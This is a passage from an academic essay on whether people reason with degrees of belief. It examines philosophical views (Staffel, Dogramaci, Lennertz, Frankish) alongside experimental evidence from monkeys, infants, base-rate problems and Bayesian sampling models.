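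But this limit applies to the hardest cases, and many problems have a structure that makes them easy. Suppose that, once we know whether a hypothesis is true, learning some of the ten pieces of evidence doesn't change the probability of the others. Then we need only 21 numbers: the prior credence in the hypothesis, and the probability of each piece of evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. For thirty pieces we need 61. The evidence about Gottlob isn't like this, because someone who hides an affair in a dingy restaurant is also more likely to choose one far from home. A mind could still ignore some of these connections, or approximate the answer by considering a small sample of possibilities.

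So Harman was right that nobody conditionalizes exactly on everything they learn, and Staffel's appeal to Type 1 capacity doesn't change that. But people can still reason with credences, because such reasoning doesn't have to be exact. Staffel emphasizes capacity less in her later work. In the exchange with Clarke, she writes that people are at best approximate conditionalizers. According to *Settling the Unsettled*, her book *Unsettled Thoughts* argues that imperfect thinkers should try to approximate the Bayesian ideal and that they benefit more the closer they get.

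### Are credences beliefs about probability?

If Waltraud's credence of 0.6 is just an outright belief that Hinz is 60% likely to be free, she is reasoning with outright beliefs. Staffel asks us to suppose that Waltraud has no outright beliefs about probability, but this is possible only if a person can have a credence without such beliefs.

In *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, Dogramaci (2018) denies this. He claims that, necessarily, it is correct to attribute a credence to someone if and only if it is correct to attribute the corresponding belief about chance. By "chance" he means how strongly a body of evidence supports something. In this sense, the chance that the bent coin will land heads is one half on your evidence, even though the bend makes the coin favour one side.

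The simplest explanation of this connection would be that credences *are* beliefs about chance. Dogramaci is inclined to accept this reductive view but doesn't rely on it. His biconditional is weaker, because two states can occur together in every case without being the same state.

*Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz, 2025) gives some reasons for the reductive view. The view could explain why you shouldn't be 75% confident both that it will rain and that it won't, because you would believe two things that can't both be true. Lennertz admits that this works only if our ordinary notion of probability obeys the mathematical laws. The view also makes sense of complicated thoughts, such as that a package has a 50% chance of having arrived if the postman is at least twice as likely to be back from holiday as the post office is to have lost it. This is just a long thought if the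 probabilities are part of what you think, but if they are degrees of an attitude, it is hard to say which attitude you have.

The main objection is a version of an example by Jason Konek. Amy knows that the post office has delivered her package if and only if the last digit of a certain enormous prime number, 2 multiplied by itself 82,589,933 times minus 1, is 1 or 3. She knows that it must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't worked it out. She is 0.5 confident that her package has arrived. But she doesn't believe that this is 50% probable on her evidence, because she knows that her evidence settles the matter one way or the other. (Powers of 2 end in 2, 4, 8 and 6 in turn. This one ends in 2, so the prime ends in 1 and she has her package.)

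Lennertz replies that Amy *accepts* that the probability is 50%, without believing it. Accepting something means relying on it for some purpose. An engineer, for example, might use Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land while thinking that Einstein's are closer to the truth. Acceptance explains why Amy would bet at even odds, or ask a neighbour to check her porch. Lennertz leaves open whether acceptance also counts as a credence. If it does, credences are thoughts about probability but not always beliefs. Otherwise, Amy has no credence of 0.5 and only behaves as if she had one.

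Both options have problems. Amy could have accepted a probability of 20% or 90%, so we need to explain why 50% was the sensible choice. The obvious explanation is that she is half confident that the number ends in 1 or 3, but this is another credence of the kind that Lennertz is trying to explain. Acceptance is also a poor fit for fast changes of mind, because on Michael Bratman's account, which Lennertz follows, we can accept things at will and for practical reasons. The driver didn't choose to become less confident when she saw the brake lights. Lennertz can say that she changed a belief about probability and that only unusual cases like Amy's involve acceptance, but then two kinds of state play what seemed to be a single role.

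### Creatures without a concept of probability

The reductive view also bears on who can have credences. A dog may get up when it hears a car outside and run to the door when it hears the key in the lock. It seems more confident that its owner is home when it hears the key. If this confidence is a belief about chance, the dog must apparently have a concept of chance. Critics of the reductive view, including Frankish and David Christensen, think this requirement is too demanding for animals and young children.

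Dogramaci answers that we should attribute the concept to any creature we want to credit with credences. He also cites evidence that infants are sensitive to probabilities, including a 2008 study by Xu and Garcia. But we would expect an infant with graded confidence to show this sensitivity whether or not she has beliefs about chance. If having the concept requires only graded confidence, the objection no longer applies, but most of the difference between the two views is also lost.

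Staffel now makes a similar point. In the exchange with Clarke, she distinguishes treating something as true from treating it as uncertain, and says that a theory can describe the uncertainty either as a degree of an attitude or as part of what someone believes. She suspects that, for most purposes, these may be two notations for the same thing. The reductive view would make it easier to show that people can reason with credences, because nobody doubts that they can reason with outright beliefs. It creates a problem only if beliefs about chance also require a sophisticated concept, since then neither the dog nor the toddler who says "Dada!" could reason with credences.

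### Marking a content with a degree

If credences aren't beliefs about probability, we have to explain how a thinker could follow a rule that applies to them. Broome already has a way to include attitudes other than belief. Believing that you will raise money for famine relief and intending to raise it have the same content, but only the intention would normally lead you to intend to run a sponsored marathon. So he takes reasoning to operate on *marked contents*, which are pairs of a content and an attitude, such as (you will raise money; intention).

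Dietrich and Staras (2022), in *Reasoning in attitudes*, turn this into a formal model. A rule consists of a set of attitudes to start from and an attitude to conclude with. They point out that English has words to mark some attitudes when we reason in inner speech, such as "shall" for an intention and "rather" for a preference. Their list of attitudes includes belief, desire, intention, preference and indifference, and it is easy to add one for each degree of confidence. A simple rule would then be:

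from (it will rain; credence 0.7), derive (it won't rain; credence 0.3).

In general, the rule takes you from a credence of *x* in something to a credence of 1 − *x* in its denial. You can follow it without the concept of probability, just as, according to Broome, children can reason from their intentions before they have the concept of an intention. Not requiring the concept is an advantage over the reductive view. Words like "maybe", "probably" and "almost certainly" also roughly mark degrees of belief, but we have no separate words for 0.7 and 0.71. If conscious reasoning needs such markers, it can use only a few broad levels of confidence.

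In Dietrich and Staras's model, reasoning can only add attitudes. That is fine for a new intention, but the racegoer who becomes 0.5 confident in Bacon must also stop being 0.3 confident in him, or he will have two credences in the same thing. So we need rules that replace attitudes. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, find a related limit. Reasoning of Broome's kind can supply an attitude that your other attitudes require, such as belief in the conclusion of a modus ponens argument. It can't in general make you consistent, because consistency may require giving up an attitude. For example, someone who is 0.75 confident in a claim and 0.30 confident in its denial must give up at least one of those credences to be consistent.

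The other difficulty is that marked contents can't be parts of longer thoughts. Broome says it is nonsense to put "if" in front of one, because a pair of a content and an attitude isn't something that could be true. So we can't use marked contents to build Lennertz's thought about the postman and the post office. Perhaps people have both kinds of state, with simple credences in the attitude and complicated ones in the content.

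### Dogramaci's permissions

Broome complained that Bayesians don't explain how a person could reason her way to satisfying their requirements. Dogramaci tries to supply some of the missing rules. Leaving out some qualifications, they are:

- If you know that *p*, you may become certain of *p*.
- If you know that *p* and *q* can't both be true, and your credences in them are *x* and *y*, you may adopt a credence of *x* + *y* in "*p* or *q*". You may also start from your credence in "*p* or *q*" and adjust the other two so that they add up to it.
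- If your credence in *p* is *x*, and your credence in *q* given *p* is *y*, you may adopt a credence of *xy* in "*p* and *q*".

For example, if half the cars on a road are red and a sixth of the red ones are BMWs, you may become 1/12 confident that the next car will be a red BMW. You may do this only if all the credences you start from are rational and you don't have strong enough reasons against the conclusion.

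Dogramaci's rules are permissions because standard Bayesian requirements are impossible to meet. The laws of probability give every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so a coherent thinker would have to be certain whether the trillionth digit of π is a 2. Dogramaci thinks someone who hasn't worked it out can be perfectly rational in having a credence of 1/10 that it is. His rules allow her to become certain once she has a proof, but don't require her to look for one.

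In the horse race, the racegoer can combine these rules. Once he knows that Aristotle can't win, he may become certain that Bacon, Confucius or Descartes will, and then adjust his credences in those three so that they add up to 1. But this alone would let him choose 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. To get the right answer, he can use the rule for "and" in reverse, which Dogramaci also allows. His credence that Bacon wins and Aristotle doesn't is 0.3, and his credence that Aristotle doesn't win is 0.6, so his credence in Bacon given that Aristotle doesn't win must be 0.5. He still needs conditionalization to turn this into his new credence in Bacon. Dogramaci doesn't reject conditionalization, but he thinks we would need to justify it by more basic rules.

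Dogramaci's rules also leave some choices open. Suppose you are 0.3 confident that Smith will get a job, 0.3 confident that Jones will, and 0.8 confident that one of them will. You may lower the 0.8 to 0.6, or raise the other two to 0.4 each. He admits he doesn't know how to say in general which you should do.

The more serious limitation for us is that he designed these rules for conscious, active, slow reasoning. He follows Staffel in calling automatic processes reasoning too, but he expects them to use fallible heuristics, which psychologists rather than philosophers will have to discover. So his rules show how a person could deliberately reason with credences, but we can't use them to work out what happened in the moment after your friend's phone call.

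### Logical rules with uncertain premises

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory does apply to automatic inference, but it relies on logical rules built into the mind, and it isn't obvious that these can work with degrees. In modus ponens, accepting both premises is enough to settle the conclusion. Credences in the premises are not. Suppose you are 0.9 confident that it rained, and 0.9 confident that the streets are wet given that it rained. Your credence that they are wet should be:

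0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × Cr(wet | no rain).

The last term depends on things like street cleaning and burst pipes, which the premises don't mention, so your credence in the conclusion can be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.91. If you are only 0.6 confident in each premise, the range is 0.36 to 0.76, and you might have to think that the streets are probably dry. The lower limit keeps falling as the chain gets longer. If you start at 0.9 and are 0.9 confident in each step, the lowest permissible credence after six steps is 0.48.

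Moving the degrees into the contents doesn't avoid this. A built-in rule that goes from "probably *p*" and "if *p*, probably *q*" to "probably *q*" would have the right form but would often give a bad answer. Dogramaci mentions a similar problem that Seth Yalcin found with modus tollens. Your dog isn't likely to bark tonight, and it will probably bark if a burglar breaks in, but it doesn't follow that no burglar will break in.

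A logical rule can therefore take you from thoughts about rain to a thought about wet streets, but something else must determine how confident you become. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hope to add a probabilistic computation to their theory to do this. If an account of it works, the logical rule may explain why you arrived at the thought, while the computation explains why you are 0.85 confident in it. Until we have such an account, their theory supports automatic inference between outright beliefs much better than between credences.

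### Two levels of belief, or no credences at all

In *Mind and Supermind* (2004), Frankish proposes that the mind has a basic level, where belief is non-conscious and comes in degrees, and a higher level, where belief is conscious and outright. He takes an outright belief to be a policy of using something as a premise in conscious reasoning. In case A, your non-conscious credence that Gottlob is lying might jump from 0.05 to 0.68, and this might lead you to adopt the policy of treating that claim as true, for instance when you decide to ring Waltraud.

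This division would explain why people are poor at conscious arithmetic with probabilities yet often act sensibly under uncertainty. It fits Waltraud's case less well, because she seems to think consciously about how confident she is that Hinz will be free. Frankish could reply that she consciously holds outright beliefs about what is likely. But if we allow that reply every time someone reasons consciously with a credence, no example of conscious thought could count against his division.

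Staffel also accepts both kinds of state but doesn't assign them to different levels. In the exchange with Clarke, she says that we treat many things as true in one context and as uncertain in another. She normally takes it for granted that the 9.30 bus will get her to campus by 10. On a day when being late would be a disaster, she considers the small chance that it won't and takes an earlier bus.

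Switching in this way can change the credences themselves. Suppose you are wondering whether it will rain during a tennis match, but can't remember where the match is. You are 0.48 confident that it is in New York, 0.48 that it is in Boston and 0.04 that it is in Los Angeles. Your credences in rain in the three cities are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. Your credence in rain at the match should then be:

0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772.

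If you ignore Los Angeles, your credences in New York and Boston go up to 0.5 each and the answer becomes 0.8. That is close enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella, and outright belief seems useful because it lets us ignore such remote possibilities. But we have to readjust all our other credences whenever we start or stop ignoring a possibility. Staffel argues that doing this perfectly would be so much work that it would cancel out the benefit, and concludes that people may have to put up with some incoherence. Kinney agrees that her model of the procedure is as intractable as full conditionalization. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, Staffel adds that a credence can be either a step toward a conclusion or the conclusion itself, whereas a belief is suitable only as a conclusion.

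Richard Holton doubts that we have credences. He thinks our minds are too limited to have a precise degree of confidence in everything and never form outright beliefs, as many theorists think we do. Instead, we cope by settling some questions and leaving others open. Dogramaci lists him among those who hold that what we call a credence is an outright belief about probability. On that view, Holton can still accept that people can think rain is 70% likely.

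A sceptic could go further and deny that we distinguish degrees at all, claiming that we only rule some things out and treat the rest as possible. That would be hard to reconcile with people's behaviour if they take account of differences between possibilities they regard as open. The changed version of the party example would test this. Waltraud has ruled nothing out, and she leans towards Friday for two of her three friends. If she still chooses Saturday because she is so much surer of Franz, she distinguishes degrees of likelihood, whether these are degrees of her attitude or part of what she believes.

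## Testing whether fast human judgement revises degrees of belief

Waltraud can take all afternoon to plan her party. To test whether a fast process also uses degrees of likelihood, an experimenter needs a task that leaves no time for planning and that someone with graded confidence would perform differently from someone who only ever thinks "left" or "right". Case B comes close. If the observer only reports which way the blurred pattern drifted, both kinds of thinker will press the same keys. But if she can also decline to answer, for a penalty, only someone with graded confidence will know when to decline.

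### Monkeys that can decline to answer

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, gave two monkeys a task of this kind. A cloud of dots moved for 100 to 900 milliseconds, with some drifting together to the left or right. After a delay, the monkey looked at one of two targets to report the direction. A correct answer earned juice, and a wrong one earned none and led to a short wait. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots vanished. Choosing it always earned juice, but only about 80% as much as a correct answer, so a monkey that wants as much juice as possible should choose it when less than about 80% sure of the direction.

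The monkeys chose the safe target more often when the motion was weak or brief. A monkey could do this without any sense of how sure it is, just by learning that weak motion usually ends badly. More importantly, when the monkeys turned the safe target down, they were right more often than on equally difficult trials where it never appeared. Suppose a monkey would get 70 out of 100 equally difficult trials right. If it opts out of 40 at random, it will still be right on about 70% of the rest. But if it opts out of the 40 where its evidence is weakest, and would have got only 20 of those right, it will be right on 50 of the other 60, or 83%. The monkeys' accuracy improved in this way even when the experimenters replayed exactly the same dots, so they can't have been responding only to what was on the screen.

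Kiani and Shadlen also recorded from 70 neurons in the parietal cortex. These fired fast before the monkey chose one direction and slowly before it chose the other. When the monkey was going to choose the safe target, they fired at an intermediate rate, even before that target had appeared. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) found that such neurons also carry information about whether a choice is correct when monkeys answer in their own time. These are only correlations, but *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports an experiment that used light to silence a small cluster of motion-sensitive neurons. This biased both the monkeys' choices and their confidence, but only temporarily.

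In these tasks, the evidence arrives in a single short stream, so any revision is hard to see. Yang and Shadlen (2007) instead showed monkeys four shapes, one after another, before the monkeys chose between two targets. The sum of the shapes' weights was the base-10 logarithm of the odds that a particular target would give a reward. Adding weights is Bayes' theorem in another form, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. Shapes weighing 0.5 and 0.3, for example, give odds of 10^0.8, or about 6.3 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. A third shape weighing −0.7 reduces the odds to 10^0.1, or about 1.26 to 1, which is 56%. The monkeys learned to combine the shapes, and the activity of their parietal neurons reflected the additions and subtractions.

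Kiani and Shadlen conclude that even a choice between two options leaves behind a quantity that represents "degree of belief". But they also suggest that their monkeys could have learned by association how often a given level of neural activity, after a given time, leads to juice. *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* describes an artificial network that learned the same task and opted out in a similar pattern. Melis (2026) explains in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology* that psychologists who study animals treat gradual improvement as a mark of association and success on the first trial as a mark of inference. Kiani and Shadlen collected 150,558 trials from their two monkeys, which gave the animals plenty of time to improve gradually.

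Other researchers take such behaviour as a sign that monkeys can introspect on their confidence. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance*, they measured how long a monkey was willing to keep pressing its chosen picture to get a reward, which took between about 5 and 11 seconds. On either interpretation, the monkey has a graded internal state and uses it to choose. The association explains how the monkey learned to use the state, but doesn't show that the state isn't graded. So the experiments are good evidence for something like a credence, but much weaker evidence for reasoning.

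It is also debatable whether these decisions are non-deliberative. Shadlen and Kiani (2013) describe them as involving deliberation, because the animal can collect evidence without having to act on it at once. Deliberation in this sense isn't Type 2 processing by Evans and Stanovich's definition, which requires working memory. But the monkeys had to remember their answer for over a second, and a sceptic could ask whether they would have bet as well if they had to remember something else at the same time.

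### Uncertainty in the visual cortex

Walker, Cotton, Ma and Tolias (2020), in *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex*, looked for graded states at an earlier stage of vision. Monkeys saw a tilted pattern and judged whether it came from a class with mostly small tilts or one with a wide range of tilts. The right answer depends on how clearly the monkey sees. Suppose the tilts have a standard deviation of 3° in the narrow class and 15° in the wide one. A monkey with perfect vision should answer "wide" for any tilt beyond about 5.5°. If blur adds an error of about 10°, the monkey should answer "wide" only when the tilt looks greater than about 13.4°, because blur will often make an upright pattern look tilted by 9°.

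The researchers used the activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex to estimate how likely each tilt was. The spread of these likelihoods varied between trials, even when the picture was equally clear, and taking the spread into account helped predict the monkey's choices. So the neurons carried information about uncertainty, and the monkey's decisions seem to have depended on that information.

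Researchers disagree about how neurons carry this information. Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, propose that each pattern of activity is a sample from a probability distribution, so activity varies more when the animal is less certain. *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* instead attributes the signal to fluctuations in how strongly neurons respond. A graded state can also be wrong. According to *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference*, published in 2025, people take the unreliability of their hearing into account but underestimate it, so they adjust for it too little.

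### Infants and the lottery machine

Monkeys practise these tasks for months, but researchers can test infants on events they have never seen. Téglás, Girotto and colleagues (2007), in *Intuitions of probabilities shape expectations about the future at 12 months*, showed 12-month-olds films of three yellow objects and a blue one bouncing around in a container. A screen then hid the container, and one object came out of an opening at the bottom. The infants looked longer if it was the blue one, presumably because they were surprised. When a bar kept the yellow objects away from the opening, the infants looked longer if a yellow one came out, so they weren't just more interested in the odd one out.

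Cesana-Arlotti, Téglás and Bonatti (2012), in *The Probable and the Possible at 12 Months*, suggest that infants imagine what could happen next and compare the number of possibilities of each kind. An infant who compared three possibilities with one could expect yellow without having any particular degree of confidence. Consistent with this suggestion, 12-month-olds have failed on a similar task with twelve objects of one kind and four of another. The ratio is the same, but there are too many objects to keep track of.

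*Pure reasoning in 12-month-old infants as probabilistic inference* (Téglás, Vul and colleagues, 2011) provides better evidence of degrees of belief, because the infants had to weigh two considerations. The films varied which objects were nearest the opening when the screen appeared, and how long the screen stayed. After 0.04 seconds, only a nearby object could have got out, and the infants' looking times depended on distance alone. After 1 second, looking times depended on both distance and the number of each kind of object. After 2 seconds, the objects' earlier positions no longer mattered, and looking times depended only on the number of each kind.

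The researchers predicted the looking times with a model that simulates paths the objects could take and estimates how likely an outcome is from the share of paths that end in it. The model predicted looking times about as well with four simulated paths as with thousands. This makes it more plausible as a description of what infants do, since an infant can hardly imagine thousands of paths in a second.

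However, results with infants are fragile. In *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events*, Yeung, Denison and Johnson (2016) showed 8- to 11-month-olds a ball drawn from a container in which none, half or all of the balls were of that colour. The infants looked at the whole scene for about as long in each case, even when the draw was impossible. A difference appeared only in a finer analysis of where they looked. In a check reported in *Expecting the Unexpected*, infants of 12 to 17 months looked longer at an outcome with a probability of 0.05 than at one with 0.95, but on average by only about a third of a standard deviation. The main experiments in that paper come closer to showing revision, since they suggest that infants change what they expect when they see that someone else is surprised.

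### Base rates at speed

Experimenters can ask adults how confident they are and make them answer quickly. In a typical base-rate problem, Jake belongs to a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors, and most people say he is a doctor after reading a short description that makes him sound like one. The odds beforehand are 199 to 1 that he is a nurse, so the description would have to fit doctors 199 times as often as nurses to make the two equally likely.

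According to the traditional dual-process explanation, the stereotype comes to mind at once and using the numbers requires deliberation. Pennycook, Trippel, Handley and Thompson (2014), in *Base Rates: Both Neglected and Intuitive*, tested this by telling people to answer some problems from the description alone. If using the numbers required deliberation, people could have ignored them, but they were slower and less confident when the numbers conflicted with the description. The numbers interfered with judgements based on the description as much as the description interfered with judgements based on the numbers, and a time limit didn't remove the effect.

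*Biased but in Doubt* (De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman, 2011) found that even people who gave the stereotypical answer were less sure of it when the base rate favoured the other answer. In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys found the same drop in confidence when people gave their first answers under a deadline and a memory load. So the base rate seems to affect people's confidence quickly even when it doesn't change their answer, as we would expect if it lowered a credence without bringing it below one half.

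But the drop might also come from a conflict between two plain thoughts, "he sounds like a doctor" and "they're nearly all nurses", neither of which involves a degree of belief. To tell these explanations apart, we need to vary the numbers. If people combine degrees of belief, a group of 700 nurses and 300 doctors should also lower their confidence, though by less. In *Are we good at detecting conflict during reasoning?*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2012) found that people took longer when the description conflicted with the base rates, but only if the base rates were extreme. Perhaps a moderate base rate lowers confidence too little to slow people down, or perhaps people only notice when a group is nearly all of one kind, which would require only a few rough levels of confidence.

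### Linda, engineers and lawyers

People's considered judgements of probability are often poor. In 1973, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that a set of descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that it came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. When asked how likely it was that the men described were engineers, the first group answered 50% on average and the second 55%. However strong or weak the evidence in a description, the second group's odds should be about 5.4 times the first group's, since (70/30) / (30/70) ≈ 5.4. So if the first group is right to say 50%, the second should say about 84%.

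Ten years later, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a single, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable than the first. This error is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

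Some take such errors to show that people don't have credences. Tversky and Kahneman themselves explained the errors by proposing that people judge how closely Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller. Resemblance comes in degrees, but it isn't the same as confidence. A copy of a Rembrandt can look very like a Rembrandt even when you are certain that it's a copy. If people report resemblance when experimenters ask about probability, their answers needn't be evidence of their credences at all.

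However, people also act on these judgements, or at least say they would. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people which of the two claims they would rather bet on, 56% still chose the conjunction. If we accept Ramsey's idea that the degree of a belief is roughly how far we are prepared to act on it, these people were more confident in the conjunction. They therefore had credences, even though they formed them from resemblance, which is a bad way to do it.

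The wording of the question also matters. In another problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked some people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About two-thirds gave a higher figure for the second. Others estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group, and only about a quarter of them made this mistake. The change in wording would be unlikely to make the error so much less common if people had no graded attitudes to begin with.

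Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori suggested in 2008 that people may be reporting how much the description of Linda changes the probability, rather than the probability itself. For example, before reading the description, someone might be 0.05 confident that such a woman is a bank teller and 0.01 confident that she is a feminist bank teller. Afterwards, the figures might be 0.04 and 0.03. Both pairs are coherent. But the description has lowered the first figure and tripled the second, so a person who reports the change will choose the feminist bank teller. Her answer would be wrong even though she had revised her degrees of belief well.

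So these errors are better evidence that people mishandle their credences than that they have none. The 5-point difference between Kahneman and Tversky's groups was much too small, but it was statistically reliable, and people with no degrees of belief about the men's jobs should have shown no difference. Over and Evans report further evidence from conditionals. People judge many sentences of the form "if p then q" to be as probable as q given p, which suggests that they have the conditional credences that conditionalization requires. But people in those experiments usually have time to think, so the results don't show that a fast process uses such credences.

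### Conforming to Bayes' rule without following it

Even a perfect score on these problems would not show how people reached their answers. A monkey might learn from experience how often it is right at each of ten strengths of motion and five durations, fifty cases in all. It could then bet exactly as Bayes' theorem recommends by recalling how often it had been right in the case at hand. Its behaviour would conform to the theorem, but it would not be combining a prior probability with new evidence.

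Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, proposed a test for this, *Bayesian transfer*. The experimenter changes one ingredient, such as the prior probability or the payoff, and sees how the person responds on the next trial. Someone who represents the ingredients separately can combine the new one with the old ones immediately, but someone with a table has to learn new entries. In case A, if you learn that Gottlob is unusually honest and at once give less weight to such reports about him, you aren't using a table of past sightings. The infants' response to the bar is also hard to explain by a table, because they hadn't learned from experience which objects usually came out.

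We see certain shaded discs as bumps because our visual system assumes that light comes from above. Adams, Graham and Ernst (2004) let people touch the objects, whose felt shapes matched the shading they would have if the light came from a different direction. This shifted the assumption, and the shift carried over to a different task, judging how light or dark a surface was. If people had only learned which discs were bumps, their judgements in the second task would not have changed.

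In *A Realist Perspective on Bayesian Cognitive Science* (2020), Michael Rescorla uses results of this kind to defend realism about Bayesian models. He argues that when a Bayesian model explains people's behaviour well, we have reason to think that their minds contain states roughly like the model's credences, and that these states interact roughly as the model describes. Without a separate state corresponding to the prior, it would be hard to explain why changing the prior has the right effect on several tasks. On the rival *as-if* reading, the model only summarises how people respond to what they see, and any mechanism might produce those responses.

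Defenders of as-if readings can point out that some Bayesian models are very flexible. A theorist can make almost any behaviour look Bayesian by assuming that people have peculiar priors or are wrong about how reliable their senses are. For example, *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* accounts for the mismatch between monkeys' confidence and their accuracy by supposing that they reason correctly from an incomplete picture of the task. That may be true, but a good fit is weak evidence for it if the theorist could have fitted the opposite result too. A successful prediction is more convincing, such as Kiani and Shadlen's. They set their model's three free parameters using other results, then correctly predicted how accurate the monkeys would be when they turned down the safe target.

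Realism seems justified where people pass transfer tests, but passing them doesn't show that people follow Bayes' rule in Broome's sense. For that, the result would also have to seem right to them, and nobody looking at a bump regards the direction of the light as a premise.

### Estimating 0.68 from five mental samples

Sanborn and Chater (2016), in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities*, propose a mechanism that would explain both people's successes and their errors. They suggest that the mind imagines particular possibilities, with likely ones coming to mind more often, and judges by how many are of each kind instead of calculating probabilities. This also avoids most of the work that led Harman to reject conditionalization, because a few imagined possibilities can be enough.

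Suppose the true probability that Gottlob lied, given what you know, is 0.68. Your mind imagines five ways in which the sighting could have come about, and in each one he lied with a probability of 0.68. You then take the proportion of lies as your estimate. The table shows how often each result would occur. (The last column gives a corrected estimate, which I'll explain below.)

| Lies among the five samples | Simple estimate | How often this happens | Corrected estimate |
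|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 15.2% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 32.2% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 34.2% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1 | 14.5% | 0.86 |

With five samples, you will never arrive at exactly 0.68. Most of the samples will be lies about 81% of the time, so five are usually enough to decide whether to be suspicious, but not how suspicious to be. About one time in seven you would be certain that Gottlob lied, and about one time in five you would think he probably told the truth.

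In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) add the correction. Five samples are few, so a sensible thinker shouldn't become certain just because they all agree. In a simple version of the proposal, she uses the same formula as the ideal observer of a coin, (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of lies and n the number of samples. This moves every estimate towards one half. With five samples, the average estimate is 0.63 for a true probability of 0.68, and 0.18 for a true probability of 0.05. People do tend to avoid extreme probabilities in this way.

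Sampling also leads to conjunction fallacies. Suppose the true probability is 0.10 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.08 that she is a feminist bank teller, and that people estimate each from five fresh samples. The conjunction will get the higher estimate 22% of the time, the single claim 29%, and otherwise they will tie. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people also draw fewer samples for more complicated claims. With ten samples for the single claim and five for the conjunction, the average corrected estimates are 0.17 for the single claim and 0.20 for the conjunction. This difference is still too small to explain why 85% of students chose the conjunction. Linda's description probably also affects which possibilities come to mind.

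Better evidence comes from a pattern in people's errors. The laws of probability require that, for any A and B:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

If all four estimates are equally noisy and move towards one half to the same extent, the errors cancel out on average. Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, found that people's estimates did combine to about zero, even though they also committed conjunction fallacies. This result is hard to explain if people were only reporting resemblance.

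If people do sample, it isn't obvious which of their states is the credence. Your mind has a steady tendency to imagine a lie 68% of the time, but no single estimate equals 0.68. On five evenings you might arrive at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. We could call the tendency your credence and treat the estimates as imperfect measurements of it, which would suit a realist like Rescorla. But you act on the estimate you have at the time. If you ring Waltraud on an evening when your estimate is 0.8, you do so because of that estimate, not because your average is 0.68.

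### Whose probability is it?

Even if the observer's visual system in case B assigns a probability of 0.7 to leftward motion, it doesn't follow that she is 0.7 confident that the pattern moved left. Melis distinguishes what an animal itself represents from what its cognitive systems process, and the two can differ.

Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues describe an experiment in which five-year-olds watched a ball bounce around in a box with three holes on one side and one on the other, and pressed a button when it came out. The experimenters made it leave by the single hole 75% of the time. The children gradually responded faster to the ball on that side, but when asked, they still said it was more likely to come out on the side with three holes. The process that prepared their responses had adjusted to the frequencies without changing their stated opinion. If we measured the children's credences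 by their reaction times, we would attribute to them the opposite of what they told us.

Vision also seems to rely on expectations that people don't know they have. In a commentary on another team's paper, *Probabilistic Representation in Human Visual Cortex Reflects Uncertainty in Serial Decisions*, Machado De Azevedo Neto (2020) discusses the finding that people's reports of what they see are biased towards the previous stimulus, perhaps because the brain weighs past and present information by how uncertain each is. The observer in case B may therefore be more likely to report leftward motion if the last pattern moved left. She needn't believe that successive patterns tend to move the same way, and might deny it if asked.

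Some philosophers think that probabilities can be part of what a person consciously sees. In *Perceptual Confidence* (2016), John Morrison argues that experiences themselves assign degrees of confidence. When a friend walks towards you from far away, you become steadily more confident of who it is. Morrison thinks this is because your experience assigns a higher and higher degree of confidence, which you usually just accept. A rival explanation is that your experience only becomes more precise, and you then judge how much confidence the clearer view justifies.

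In *If perception is probabilistic, why does it not seem probabilistic?*, Ned Block (2018) objects that neurons that respond most to vertical motion also respond to horizontal motion, but in good conditions vertical motion doesn't look at all horizontal. If the neurons represent a range of directions with different probabilities, most of that range is missing from what we see. He also argues that sampling explains how we make decisions about what we perceive, not perception itself. In his view, the best Bayesian account of perception doesn't need probabilistic representations.

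Block's example is weaker against Morrison in case B, where the pattern is blurred and the observer is unsure. But if Morrison is right, case B involves less reasoning than it does on the rival view, because the observer's experience already assigns 0.7 to leftward motion and she accepts it, as she might accept that there is a cat on the mat. On the rival view, her experience is indistinct, and she has to use what she knows about such glimpses to reach 0.7. That step could be an inference, but it could also be a learned association of the kind that Kiani and Shadlen describe.

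We can find out more by giving the observer information that her eyes can't supply. Suppose she is 0.7 confident that the pattern moved left, having assumed that both directions were equally common. We then tell her that 80% of today's patterns move right. Her odds for left should fall from 7/3 to 7/3 × 1/4, or about 0.58, which is a credence of about 0.37. If she immediately switches to betting on right, she has combined what she saw with what she was told, and we have good reason to attribute the resulting confidence to her. If she keeps betting on left until she has seen many more patterns, the information has probably not reached the process that guides her bets, and part of her visual system may be learning the frequencies independently of what she believes.

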